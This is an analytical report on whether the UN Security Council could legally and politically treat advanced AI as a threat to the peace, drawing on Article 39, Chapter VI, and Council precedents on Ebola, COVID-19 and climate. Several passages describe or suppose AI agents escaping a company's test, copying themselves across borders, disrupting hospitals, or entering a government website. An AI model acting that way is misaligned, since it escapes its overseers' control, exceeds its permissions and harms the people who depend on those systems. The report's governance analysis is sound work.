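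Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks is more sustainable than declaring threats and makes cooperation easier. That is plausible, but their method can't establish it, because they studied what people said and not what happened afterwards. Their sample is also small, and they chose the texts themselves. They acknowledge that risk language can itself make people feel permanently insecure.

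### Who has accepted the claim?

Who a speaker needs to persuade depends on what the speaker wants. Guterres needs a majority of the General Assembly to create a new forum, but for a binding Security Council order, one permanent member's opinion can matter more than those of a hundred other governments.

The Security Council's permanent members have not jointly accepted the claim that AI is an existential threat. The United States rejects it, Russia wants other bodies to deal with AI, and China has not asked the Council to address the risk of losing control of AI. Britain and France come closest to accepting both that the danger exists and that the Council should deal with it.

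On 31 December 2025, only four of the Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement acknowledged significant risks from irresponsible use of AI, a milder claim than calling it an existential threat. Even so, Britain, which first brought AI to the Council, did not join.

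The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) similarly found that the permanent members lacked the consensus to create a Council body or a new agenda item for AI. It also found that the Council had no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. The Latvian and Greek expert group that first met in November may fill part of that gap, but it is informal.

Calling AI an existential threat has not led to exceptional measures at the UN. The Council convened its meetings on AI through ordinary procedural decisions, and the Assembly created its panel and forum the way it creates other bodies. Most of what the speakers requested in September 2026 was not exceptional either. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, companies in aviation and medicine already have to report on safety without anyone declaring an existential threat.

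They think securitization would probably have to come before a regime in which governments or an international agency registered, monitored and controlled every AI system above a certain capability. Bengio's proposal for licences is a partial step towards such a regime. Incident reporting is not, so governments that consider extinction a fantasy could still agree to it.

### From 5 speeches to 128

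The best evidence of growing attention comes from the General Assembly's annual General Debate, where the number of speeches mentioning AI rose from five in 2022 to 128 in 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

This increase is large, but it doesn't show that governments have accepted AI as an existential threat. The 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has since become part of daily life and a huge industry, so leaders would mention it far more often even if they all thought it was harmless.

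A count also treats every mention alike. President Trump's speech, which rejected any global scheme to control AI, presumably counts as one of the 128, as does a speech by a president who wants more data centres. The Center on International Cooperation lists control, accountability and equitable access as the main themes. A country that asks for equitable access wants more AI, or at least a larger share of it. The Human Rights Council's resolution that autumn, which gave priority to development, suggests that many governments want the same.

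Agreement about the danger would not be enough to make the Council act. Russia has used the words "existential risk" and still opposed Council action. A better test would measure what share of the speeches that describe AI as a threat to humanity's survival also support binding measures.

### What security language has brought so far

Supporters of security language argue that it gets the attention of senior leaders, and the seniority of the speakers in September 2026 seems to support them, but that summer's incidents probably did more. Guterres, Zeng and Bengio had given the Council similar warnings in earlier years, yet France called a meeting devoted to loss of control only after the incidents. The earlier warnings may have helped governments understand why the incidents mattered.

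The debates may also influence international law. *Aware but Unwired* argues that when states repeat phrases such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere, they contribute to customary law, which is based on what states do and what they believe the law requires. This process could take a long time to help prevent loss of control of AI, because states have mostly used that phrase about weapons and the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, opposes global governance of the technology.

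Critics worry that treating non-military threats as security issues tends to go with stronger executive power, secrecy, exceptional measures and a weaker rule of law, as Martin summarises in *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022).

The UN's record on AI offers only limited support for the fear of secrecy. The Council's formal meetings on AI were public. On 2 September 2026 it held an informal dialogue, a format that is normally private, but the subject was the use of AI in conflict prevention rather than emergencies. The long delay before Australians heard about the OpenAI agent had nothing to do with the Council. A reporting system run by security officials could still lengthen such delays, because the officials might classify the reports.

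The fear of growing state power has more support in the UN's work on terrorism. In 2021 the UN's counter-terrorism centre and its crime research institute published *Algorithms and Terrorism*, which warned that terrorists might misuse AI. They also published a guide for police and security agencies on using AI to counter terrorism online. Such work can make new surveillance seem necessary without any vote in the Council. Vuori notes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that securitization can happen through technologies and routine practices as well as leaders' speeches.

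State rivalry is a more serious problem, though it began long before the Council discussed AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that if governments treat AI mainly as a national security race, they may take less care, and one country might attack another's data centres to stop it from pulling ahead. In 2024 an American congressional commission proposed an exceptional measure, but its aim was to win the race. It recommended a programme to build human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs.

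A government acting for its own national security can also protect people in other countries. For example, if it fears biological terrorism, it may force its AI companies to add safeguards. The benefit to other countries therefore depends largely on whether the government is more afraid of the technology or of its rival.

States can also compete by claiming to speak for humanity. Vuori describes macrosecuritization by a state, in which it presents an issue as a threat to all humanity, as a bid for major-power status, and adds that it can hide narrower interests and undermine other states' sovereignty. This helps explain why Trump suspects a "globalist scheme", and why China might welcome a role for the Council even if it isn't very worried about losing control of AI.

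Sears wanted security policy to put humanity's survival first. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) called his proposal one of the first systematic efforts to connect security with existential risk, but they asked in their subtitle whether it would mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". That question is relevant to the Council because five states have a veto there. Some countries already worry about who will control AI. According to the Stimson Center, Algeria told the Council in 2025 that Africa must not become a "lab rat" for new technologies.

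Bareis and Ackerl, who study the politics of technology, argue that the story of catastrophic AI already affects who has power and locks governments into certain policies. They point to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who quoted the extinction statement in a speech in September 2023. But she then proposed a global panel of experts like the one for climate change, rather than an emergency power.

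Describing AI as a security threat has not yet put a few powerful states in charge of the issue at the UN. The Assembly's panel and forum serve all its members, and the Council has given no orders. The United States and China, however, set up their incident channel by themselves, and other countries have no guarantee that either government will pass on a warning.

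## Could the Council find that advanced AI is a threat to the peace?

The Security Council could legally find that an AI disaster, or even the general danger from AI, is a threat to the peace. The UN Charter leaves that judgement largely to the Council's members, who have applied the phrase to civil wars, terrorism and an epidemic, but never to AI. The easiest case would be a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease. Escaped AI agents would be a harder case, and a dangerous experiment that has not yet hurt anyone would be the hardest.

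### What Article 39 requires

Article 39 opens Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter on sanctions and force. Under this article, the Council decides whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If there is, it must either make recommendations or "decide what measures shall be taken" under Articles 41 and 42 to keep or restore peace. The Council must find that such a threat, breach or act exists before it can adopt enforcement measures, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*.

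A breach of the peace usually means that states have started fighting, and aggression means that one state has attacked another. A "threat to the peace" is broader because it can cover harm that has not happened yet. The Charter does not define the term. An opinion article in The National (2026) argues that the drafters wanted the Council to be flexible, but that in practice what counts as a threat now depends on the interests of the five permanent members.

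The Charter's drafters wanted to leave the Council "wide freedom of judgment" about when to intervene and by what means, according to drafting history that judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) quoted in 1995.

### How far the Council's freedom goes

The ICTY judges were looking at the drafting history because Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person to stand trial there, had argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The Council had created it in 1993 under Chapter VII.

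The trial judges rejected his argument in August 1995. They found "few limits" on the Council's powers under Chapter VII, and thought that a criminal tribunal had no business reviewing how the Council used them. In October the appeals judges also ruled against Tadić, but they did examine the Council's decision. They concluded that:

- the Council is subject to law, because the Charter gives it specific powers rather than unlimited ones;
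- "threat to the peace" is more of a political concept than "act of aggression", but a finding must at least stay within the Charter's Purposes and Principles;
- a war inside one country can be a threat to the peace, as the Council's own practice had already established.

These limits are loose. The Purposes and Principles include peace, human rights, good faith and the equality of states. A finding that members made in bad faith, for example to cripple a rival country's AI industry, would arguably violate them. But bad faith would be hard to prove if respected scientists had also warned about the danger.

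The limits are also hard to enforce. The ICTY could examine the Council's decision because its own authority to try Tadić depended on it. No court has a general power to review the Council's decisions, and the International Court of Justice said in 1971 that it had no such power over the decisions of UN bodies. A government that considered a finding on AI baseless would mostly have to persuade other governments or refuse to comply.

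Erika de Wet and Michael Wood write that the term "threat to the peace" "does not have a fixed meaning" (quoted in Maroz, *Principles of Responsible State Behavior with Respect to Activities within the Lifecycle*, 2026). Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Council's findings as "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal". It also points out that the Charter's rules depend on effects rather than on particular technologies, so the novelty of AI is no obstacle. A finding on AI is therefore legally possible, but lawyers can't show that the Council has to make one.

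### The 1992 statement

The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992) is useful for arguing that a threat to the peace need not be military. It contains a statement the president issued on behalf of all fifteen members on 31 January 1992, when the Council first met at the level of heads of state and government. The members declared that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security.

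Technology is not on that list, though AI could cause economic or social instability. The next sentence is a bigger problem for supporters of Council action, because in it the members left the solution of these problems to the whole UN membership, "working through the appropriate bodies", rather than claiming it for the Council. Russia could quote this passage to support its view that other UN bodies should deal with AI.

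The members promised more on weapons of mass destruction, calling the spread of all such weapons a threat to peace and committing themselves to preventing the spread of technology "related to the research for or production of such weapons". An AI model that helps people design a biological weapon arguably fits that description. A model that escapes from its developer would fit only if it also had that ability.

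### One situation or a general danger

The Council can make a finding about one situation or about a kind of danger that could arise anywhere. It has done both:

| Year | What the Council found to be a threat | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | South Africa's acquisition of arms | One country |
| 1992 | The human tragedy caused by the war in Somalia | One country |
| 2001 | Any act of international terrorism | Worldwide |
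| 2004 | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Worldwide |
| 2013 | The use of chemical weapons in Syria | One country |

A general finding of a threat to the peace can support duties for every state, as the Council's resolutions on terrorism and weapons proliferation showed. It also has no natural end, whereas a finding about one situation depends on particular facts and loses its basis when the situation ends. Lawyers call decisions that impose duties on every state quasi-legislative because they resemble laws. De Souza Dias (2021) writes in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the Council is presumed to act consistently with international law, and that this presumption applies especially to quasi-legislative decisions.

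The Council would have to identify a narrower threat to the peace than "advanced AI", such as the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, or the operation of highly capable systems that nobody can reliably stop. A general finding about advanced AI would be far too broad, since it would cover systems that hospitals and schools use every day. The Council has never found biology to be a threat, even though some people might use it to make weapons.

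The first version would only extend the 2004 finding, but the second would be new. Terrorists and weapons smugglers intend to do things that nearly every government condemns, whereas a company that loses control of an AI system may have been doing lawful work badly.

Few lawyers have examined how Article 39 applies to AI. The Center on International Cooperation calls the subject "underdeveloped" and wants the Council to clarify how dangers involving AI relate to its findings. Maroz, in one of the more detailed treatments, notes that the Council has not yet found any harmful effect of AI to be a threat to the peace, and that it identified no new kinds of threat from 2018 to 2023.

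She also distinguishes a "risk" from a "threat". In her view the two words express different degrees of probability, and only a threat allows the Council to order measures under Articles 41 and 42. Scientists and governments usually talk about the risks of AI, so a diplomat who wanted the Council to find a threat would have to show that the danger was more than a risk.

Maroz then lists thirteen AI-enabled threats to international peace, including massive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, an AI arms race, the integration of AI with nuclear weapons, and criminals who use AI agents to recruit other agents. Even this sympathetic lawyer does not list a case in which a well-meaning developer simply loses control of an AI system. The closest item is people carelessly combining AI with biotechnology or robotics.

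She gives a good reason for keeping the category narrow. Governments that confuse dangers to their own national security with threats to international peace may use the confusion to justify unilateral sanctions or even military action. A vague Council finding on AI could give them the same justification.

### A weaker wording, and the power to investigate

The Council can also act under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. Article 33 requires the parties to a dispute that is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" to try to settle it peacefully. The Council can recommend how, but it can't impose sanctions under this chapter.

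According to de Souza Dias, scholars still debate how much "likely to endanger" differs from a "threat to the peace", but generally accept that neither requires armed force. The Council has used the difference politically, calling the 2014 Ebola outbreak a threat to peace but saying only that the COVID-19 pandemic was likely to endanger it. Members who found Article 39's "threat to the peace" too strong for AI could choose "likely to endanger" instead.

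Article 34 is probably the more useful provision. It lets the Council investigate a dispute or "any situation which might lead to international friction" to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace, so the Council doesn't need to reach that conclusion first.

De Souza Dias defines a dispute as a claim about law or facts that the other side rejects. A "situation" is much wider and needs no formal claim. For example, if Australia demanded compensation for the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the United States denied responsibility, the two countries would have a dispute. Even if neither made a claim, the incident might count as a situation that could cause friction. Australia, or any other UN member, could bring it to the Council under Article 35.

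Australia wouldn't have to claim that the American government sent the agent. De Souza Dias makes a similar point about the SolarWinds hack of American companies and government agencies, which the United States blamed on Russia. She argues that even if Russia had no part in the hack, the two countries could have a dispute over whether Russia had failed to stop hackers from using its territory.

The Council explicitly used Article 34 in December 1946, when it sent a commission to investigate reported border violations in northern Greece. An AI commission would instead need records of what the agents did, details of the test they escaped from, and access to the developer's engineers. The developer and the host government control most of this. If they refused to cooperate, the investigation would be much less useful, though their refusal might persuade some members that there was something to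 worry about.

### A disease designed with AI

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a dangerous virus and releases it in several cities. The Council could call this a threat to the peace without any new legal theory, because its findings on terrorism and on the spread of biological weapons already cover it.

Ideally, the Council would have evidence from genetic analysis and the pattern of infections that a pathogen was released deliberately, and evidence of who was responsible. In practice, it may act with much less. On 11 March 2004, within hours of the Madrid train bombings, the Council condemned them as a threat to peace and blamed the Basque group ETA, but Islamist terrorists had carried them out. A similar mistake about a biological attack could be disastrous if members blamed a group with links to a foreign government.

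The 2001 finding after the September 11 attacks is the closest precedent, since it concerned mass murder by a group rather than a state. But the Council adopted no resolution when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995. The attackers and the victims were in one country, and the Japanese police could deal with the cult. An infectious disease would be harder to treat as one country's problem.

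The argument is weakest on AI's part in the attack. The Council could condemn the attack as terrorism and never mention AI. Before addressing AI's role, members would want the group's conversations with the model and an expert judgement on whether the group could have made the virus without the model's help. If the group had run an open model on its own computer, no company would have records of the conversations. Even with good evidence, some governments would say that terrorists also use phones and laboratories, and that the Council should concentrate on the terrorists.

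### Agents that no government sent

Suppose AI agents escape from a company's test, copy themselves to computers in several countries and disrupt hospitals and power networks. The company can't stop them, and no government wanted this to happen.

Article 39 requires a threat but not an enemy, so the lack of intent doesn't rule out a finding. The Ebola finding is the closest precedent because nobody had intended that outbreak either. The Council would need evidence that:

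- the same agents caused the disruption in the different countries;
- they were still active, or likely to become active again;
- the consequences could destabilise a country or lead governments to retaliate against each other.

The first would depend on comparing the victims' records with the developer's. The last matters most because it connects a technical accident to international peace.

The Council could base its finding on what the host government did afterwards. In March 1992 it found a threat to the peace in Libya's failure to show by concrete actions that it renounced terrorism and to respond fully to requests about the bombing of two airliners. It could make a similar finding about a government that knew where the agents were running and refused to have the computers switched off. The Council would not have to prove that the state was legally responsible. That would be very difficult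 because, as de Souza Dias explains, international law normally attributes a private group's actions to a state only if the state had effective control over them.

The Libyan precedent is weak here because the Council suspected Libyan officials of involvement in the bombings. A government that was slow to help because it didn't understand the accident would be much less blameworthy. The Center on International Cooperation also points out that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that members can attribute to someone. A hostile government could exploit this limitation by disguising an attack as an AI accident.

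Members would also disagree about how bad the damage had to be. For cyberattacks, Maroz suggests a threshold of scale and effects comparable to those of an armed attack. The Council has found threats to the peace in situations that involved no armed force, so its practice doesn't require this much. Governments that didn't want the Council to intervene would still prefer a high threshold.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify as a threat to the peace, even under a moderate threshold. It lasted days, its target was a company and the defenders contained it. The Council could still have investigated it under Article 34 as a warning.

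### A training run that has harmed no one

Finally, suppose a company plans to train a much more capable model, and leading scientists warn that nobody may be able to control it. The company and its government disagree with the scientists. No system has escaped, and training won't start for a month.

The Council would have to judge a forecast. Maroz quotes a useful test from the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, under which a risk of significant harm depends on both its "probability or foreseeability" and its "severity or magnitude". The test comes from environmental law, but Council members would need to ask about the same two factors. They would want results from the company's earlier models, its plan for containing the new one, and an independent estimate of how likely that plan was to fail. They would also want to know whether the host government was willing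 and able to stop the training if the danger grew.

Iran's nuclear programme is probably the closest precedent, because the Council ordered a government to stop technical work over what it might lead to. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research and development, although the programme had not killed anyone and Iran said it was peaceful. The Council expressed concern about proliferation and acted under Article 40, which allows provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse, but it did not explicitly call the programme a threat to the peace.

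However, the Council had three things in the Iranian case that it would lack for a training run. Iran had accepted legal limits under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors had reported that Iran broke its safeguards obligations, and everybody knew what a nuclear weapon could do. No comparable treaty limits the training of AI models, no international inspector has a right to visit the company, and scientists disagree about whether the feared system is possible.

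A proposed treaty shows how hard it would be to decide which training run was too dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states promise not to build superintelligence or allow activities that "materially advance" towards it. The commentary on the draft contrasts it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which deals with weapons that already exist, and explains that the ban is broad because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes it hard for the Council to find that a particular run is a threat now.

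Critics could argue that the Council would be acting on speculation. Article 39 requires it to determine the "existence" of a threat, and a chain of predictions may not be enough. If the Council could act on any disaster that some experts consider possible, it could interfere in almost any new technology.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a threat is by definition a danger of future harm, and that Article 1 of the Charter gives the UN the task of "prevention and removal of threats to the peace". In 1977 the Council found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat, without waiting for each weapon to be used. Security Council Report adds that the dangers of a new technology may become clear only after companies deploy it widely, when those dangers are harder to contain.

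This reply shows that the Council may act before a disaster, but not that the evidence is good enough in any particular case. A finding about a training run would be much more defensible if there were evidence that the company's existing models had repeatedly escaped and that its new safeguards had failed in tests than if it rested only on a warning about what superintelligence might do.

The Council might have a simpler reason to act if another country threatened to bomb the company's data centre. Members could treat the confrontation between the two governments as likely to endanger peace, without deciding whether the scientists were right about AI. Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is a precedent. Israel feared that Iraq would build a bomb, but the Council unanimously condemned the attack and recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.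 A government that attacked a data centre to prevent a possible catastrophe could expect a similar response.

### Is AI development a domestic matter?

The company's home government would probably also appeal to Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters that are "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". A private company trains a model in its own country, under that country's laws. The United States already argues that each government should regulate AI for its own people, so it could easily make this objection.

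The simplest reply is that Article 2(7)'s domestic-jurisdiction rule has an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so it doesn't stop the Council from imposing sanctions once it finds a threat to the peace. The ICTY appeals judges relied on this exception when Tadić complained that the tribunal violated state sovereignty. According to the ICTY's summary, they also thought sovereignty had to give way when crimes affected more than one state's interests. They were discussing atrocities, so their second argument doesn't carry over easily to a company that has committed no crime.

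Another reply is that the matter may not be essentially domestic. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that whether a matter is domestic depends on how international relations develop. A test that could release agents into other countries' hospitals concerns those countries too, wherever the company has its offices. De Souza Dias argues that disputes over digital technology can easily go beyond one state's domestic jurisdiction because the systems cross borders within seconds.

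That argument is convincing once agents have crossed a border, as they did in the Australian case, but less so for a training run on isolated computers, where the foreign harm depends on a failure that hasn't happened. The exception for enforcement measures protects sanctions from the domestic-jurisdiction objection but doesn't cover investigations or recommendations under Chapter VI. If the Council wanted only to look into a company's safety plans, it would have to show that the danger was international, even though it might be investigating to find that out.

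The objection can succeed politically even when there is a good legal reply to it. In January 2007 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar, arguing that the country's problems were internal and did not threaten international peace. The draft's sponsors had cited refugees, drugs and disease crossing into neighbouring countries.

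## What do pandemics and climate change show about the Council and non-military threats?

The Security Council unanimously adopted six resolutions on disease between 2000 and 2021, so it can agree about a non-military threat. But those resolutions mostly asked governments for help, and none imposed sanctions. In 2021 Russia vetoed a general resolution on climate change. Agreement came most easily when the emergency was obvious and no permanent member had anything to lose from the response. At the moment, advanced AI is not an obvious emergency, and at least one permanent member has something to lose from a response to it.

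### Six resolutions on disease

| Resolution | How it describes the danger | Vote | Main request | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000), HIV/AIDS | "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | Unanimous | HIV training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers | Training before deployment was standard by 2011 |
| 1983 (2011), HIV/AIDS | One of the "most formidable challenges" to societies | Unanimous | HIV prevention and care in peacekeeping missions | Hard to separate from that of 1308 |
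| 2177 (2014), Ebola in West Africa | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Unanimous | Medical aid; open borders and transport links | More political attention; effect on the outbreak uncertain |
| 2439 (2018), Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo | The threat to peace is the situation in the country, not Ebola itself | 15–0 | Safe access for health workers | Attacks on health workers continued |
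| 2532 (2020), COVID-19 | "likely to endanger" peace and security | 15–0 | A general ceasefire and a 90-day humanitarian pause | Almost none |
| 2565 (2021), COVID-19 | "likely to endanger" peace and security | 15–0 | Pauses in fighting for vaccination; fair access to vaccines | Little at first, because vaccines were scarce |

None of the six texts cites Chapter VII, and only the 2014 one makes a finding in the words of Article 39. That was the first time the Council had declared a health issue a threat to peace, according to the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory. The United Nations press summary *Unanimously Adopting 1983 (2011), Security Council Encourages Inclusion of HIV Prevention* (2011) describes the Council as reaffirming its commitment to address HIV/AIDS as a threat to international peace and security, but neither HIV resolution contains that phrase.

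The Council used stronger wording for Ebola than for COVID-19, although COVID-19 had killed far more people. It called Ebola a threat to peace after about 2,600 deaths. COVID-19 had killed about half a million people by the time members settled on "likely to endanger", which *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate* (Pobjie 2021) calls an "endangerment". Villarreal (2021) notes that the 2020 resolution led to no extraordinary measures under Chapter VII. The 2021 resolution on COVID-19 had no greater legal force, according to Jean Monnet Saar, a European law website at Saarland University. Both resolutions "demand" a ceasefire, but the Council attached no penalty for ignoring the demand.

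The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* was the most modest of these texts but probably had the most lasting effect. Council members stressed the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council in fighting AIDS, and limited their own requests mainly to the health of peacekeepers. By 2011, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon could report that troops routinely had HIV training before deployment, that more than 1,500 peacekeepers had trained as counsellors and that some 14,000 had received testing or counselling. These figures measure activity rather than infections prevented. The resolution worked to that extent because the UN runs the peacekeeping missions and can change how they operate, a power it does not have over AI companies.

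In 2018, armed groups in the eastern Congo were attacking people who were trying to stop an Ebola outbreak, and had recently killed two health workers. In *Resolution 2439 (2018)* (2018), the UN Security Council recalled its existing finding that the situation in the country threatened peace, and demanded safe access for medical staff. It therefore did not need to decide whether Ebola was itself a security threat. The Council could do something similar if escaped AI agents disrupted hospitals in a country whose war was already on its agenda. The 2018 demand did not protect health workers for long, however. In April 2019, gunmen killed a World Health Organization (WHO) doctor at a hospital in Butembo.

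### Ebola and the UN's emergency mission, 2014

Guinea confirmed the West African outbreak in March 2014, and the WHO, the UN's health agency, declared an international emergency that August. On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban asking for a coordinated international response. The Council met on 18 September.

By then cases were doubling every three weeks, and Ban told members that the response had to grow about twentyfold. Jackson Niamah, who led a team at a Médecins Sans Frontières clinic in Liberia, said by video link that people at the gates were "literally begging for their lives", according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The American ambassador said that 130 countries had co-sponsored the resolution, the most ever, though the Global Observatory gives the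 figure as 134.

The resolution connects Ebola to security because the disease was undermining the stability of the affected countries and, if uncontained, could lead to unrest and a worsening political climate. The Council therefore urged governments to send medical teams, supplies and transport. It also called on them to lift general travel and border restrictions, and asked airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. Isolating the affected countries was making it harder to get help in and punished them for admitting to an outbreak.

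At the same meeting, Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). Its tasks were to stop the outbreak, treat the infected, keep essential services going, preserve stability and prevent further outbreaks. Ban himself had decided to create it, and the General Assembly welcomed his plan the next day. The Council's resolution gave the response political support but did not establish the mission.

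The Ebola epidemic killed about 11,300 people before it ended in 2016, far fewer than the worst forecasts. It is hard to know how much credit the Council deserves. Gowan and Pradhan's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (Crisis Group, 2020) argues that the Council made the global response more urgent, but that the United States largely coordinated the successful effort. It also helped that the UN already had peacekeepers in Liberia who could assist with logistics. But cases in Liberia began to fall in the autumn of 2014, before most of the foreign-built treatment centres had opened, so changes in how Liberians cared for the sick and buried the dead must have mattered too.

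Governments did not always follow the resolution, even when they had voted for it. Australia, then a Council member, suspended visas in October for people from the affected countries. UNMEER closed in July 2015. That year an independent panel reviewing the WHO's performance advised against setting up a full UN mission in future health emergencies. It preferred a special envoy who could attract political and financial support.

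### COVID-19 and the dispute over the WHO, 2020

The WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. On 23 March Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that governments and aid workers could concentrate on the disease, and by early April he reported that armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the pandemic on 2 April. Pobjie writes that the Council, meanwhile, "remained frustratingly silent".

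The Council's members argued mainly about blame for the pandemic. According to Crisis Group, the United States at first demanded that any text refer to the "Wuhan virus", and it refused even a passing mention of the WHO after President Trump suspended funding for the agency in April. China wanted to keep out any criticism of how it had handled the outbreak, and it saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the WHO. There was less disagreement about the ceasefire. Britain, Russia and the United States wanted an exception for operations against terrorists, and the final text has one.

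In May, American and Chinese diplomats in New York were ready to accept an indirect reference to the agency, but Washington rejected the deal. Some members wanted to call a vote anyway to see whether either country would use its veto. France and Tunisia, which were drafting the text, decided against it.

The Council adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July 2020, 111 days after the WHO declared a pandemic, according to UNIDIR's *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call*. Heusgen (2020) sent the text to member states in *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council*. The resolution does not name the WHO, but it mentions the General Assembly's April resolution, which asks countries to follow the WHO's guidelines.

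A month later, Crisis Group judged the practical effects "all but nil". Only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had explicitly cited the resolution when it offered to stop fighting, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Many groups that had welcomed Guterres's appeal in the spring had gone back to war. Faster Council action might have encouraged some of them to hold their fire longer, though Crisis Group saw strong reasons to doubt it. That September, Guterres told members that the pandemic was a test of international cooperation that "we have essentially failed" (United Nations, 2020).

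The next COVID-19 resolution took only two weeks to negotiate. Britain proposed it in February 2021, a month after Joe Biden became president and began to repair relations with the WHO. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 February 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021) shows that in the resolution the Council praised the agency's "key leadership role" and admitted that the earlier ceasefire call "was not fully heeded". Crisis Group's *A Fresh Chance for the Security Council to Tackle COVID-19* (2021) attributes the speed to a "Biden effect".

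That explanation is persuasive because the disease and the five permanent members were the same as in 2020. But five of the elected members had changed, and the new text had a more practical aim. UN agencies had been arranging local truces for vaccination since the 1980s. In 2005, three days of truce in Sudan allowed health workers to vaccinate more than five million children against polio.

The Council agreed to ask armed groups to let vaccinators through, but it could not produce vaccines, and many vaccinators did not yet have any to deliver. By late July 2021 COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had delivered about 136 million doses, against a target of two billion for the year, according to Security Council Report's *December 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021).

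### The climate draft, 2021

The Council has debated climate change and security since 2007. In 2020 Germany drafted a resolution that would have created a UN envoy for the subject, but dropped it after the Trump administration promised to veto it, Crisis Group reported. Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021 with a text based on the German one, and by then the United States supported the idea.

Their draft described the effects of climate change as "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". It would have asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years on climate-related security risks in places on the Council's agenda. It also encouraged peacekeeping missions to bring in climate expertise, as Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) explains. The sponsors had already removed a passage about appointing a special representative. SIPRI, a peace research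 institute in Stockholm, thought the draft's main purpose was the symbolic one of putting the subject firmly on the Council's agenda.

On 13 December twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against and China abstained. Russia's vote was enough to defeat it, although 113 countries had co-sponsored the text. The three countries that did not support it gave overlapping reasons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*:

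- Russia said that the draft distracted from the real causes of conflict and that a general mandate on climate would be a "ticking time bomb".
- India said that rich countries were trying to evade their responsibilities in the UN climate talks, including the $1 trillion in finance that it thought they should provide. It objected to giving the subject to a body that does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries.
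- China said that the link between climate and conflict was complex, and that the text could give developed countries new excuses. It preferred the Council to deal with climate in particular countries.

Before the vote, all three had sent nearly identical letters arguing that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns". The draft instead treated climate change as something that can make conflicts worse, which is easier to defend. The objection about power was stronger. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, warned that bringing climate to the Council and then trying to use Chapter VII "might be very dangerous". The draft requested reports, training and expertise rather than sanctions, but it could have made it easier to demand stronger action later.

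Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not one on climate change. One difference is that the COVID-19 texts called for pauses in fighting during a particular crisis, whereas the climate draft would have given the Council a new subject with no obvious end. Russia objected to "creating a new area for the Council's work".

Russia was more flexible about a single region. It offered a statement on the Sahel that mentioned climate change, using language from Resolution 2349, the Council's 2017 text on the Lake Chad Basin. NUPI's *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council* points out that Russia also accepted a decision on climate cooperation at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that same month. That organisation works by consensus and lacks the Council's power to impose sanctions. Russia therefore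 seems to have objected at least partly to the Council's involvement, and not to every mention of climate as a security problem.

### What made agreement easier

Four conditions help explain why the Council united so quickly over Ebola:

| Condition | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 | Climate change, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible emergency | Yes | Yes | Partly; much of the harm builds up slowly |
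| A defined region | Yes; mainly three countries | No | No |
| A technical body already in charge | Yes; the Council backed the WHO | Yes, but the United States opposed naming it | Yes, but opponents wanted the UN climate talks to replace Council action |
| No blame on a permanent member | Yes | No; the United States blamed China | No; India and China blamed developed countries |

The Council eventually adopted a text on COVID-19, so these conditions are not strict requirements. They seem to affect how quickly members agree and how far they will go. Good relations among the permanent members are apparently not essential either. In 2014 they were quarrelling over Syria and Ukraine, but the United States and China still worked together against Ebola.

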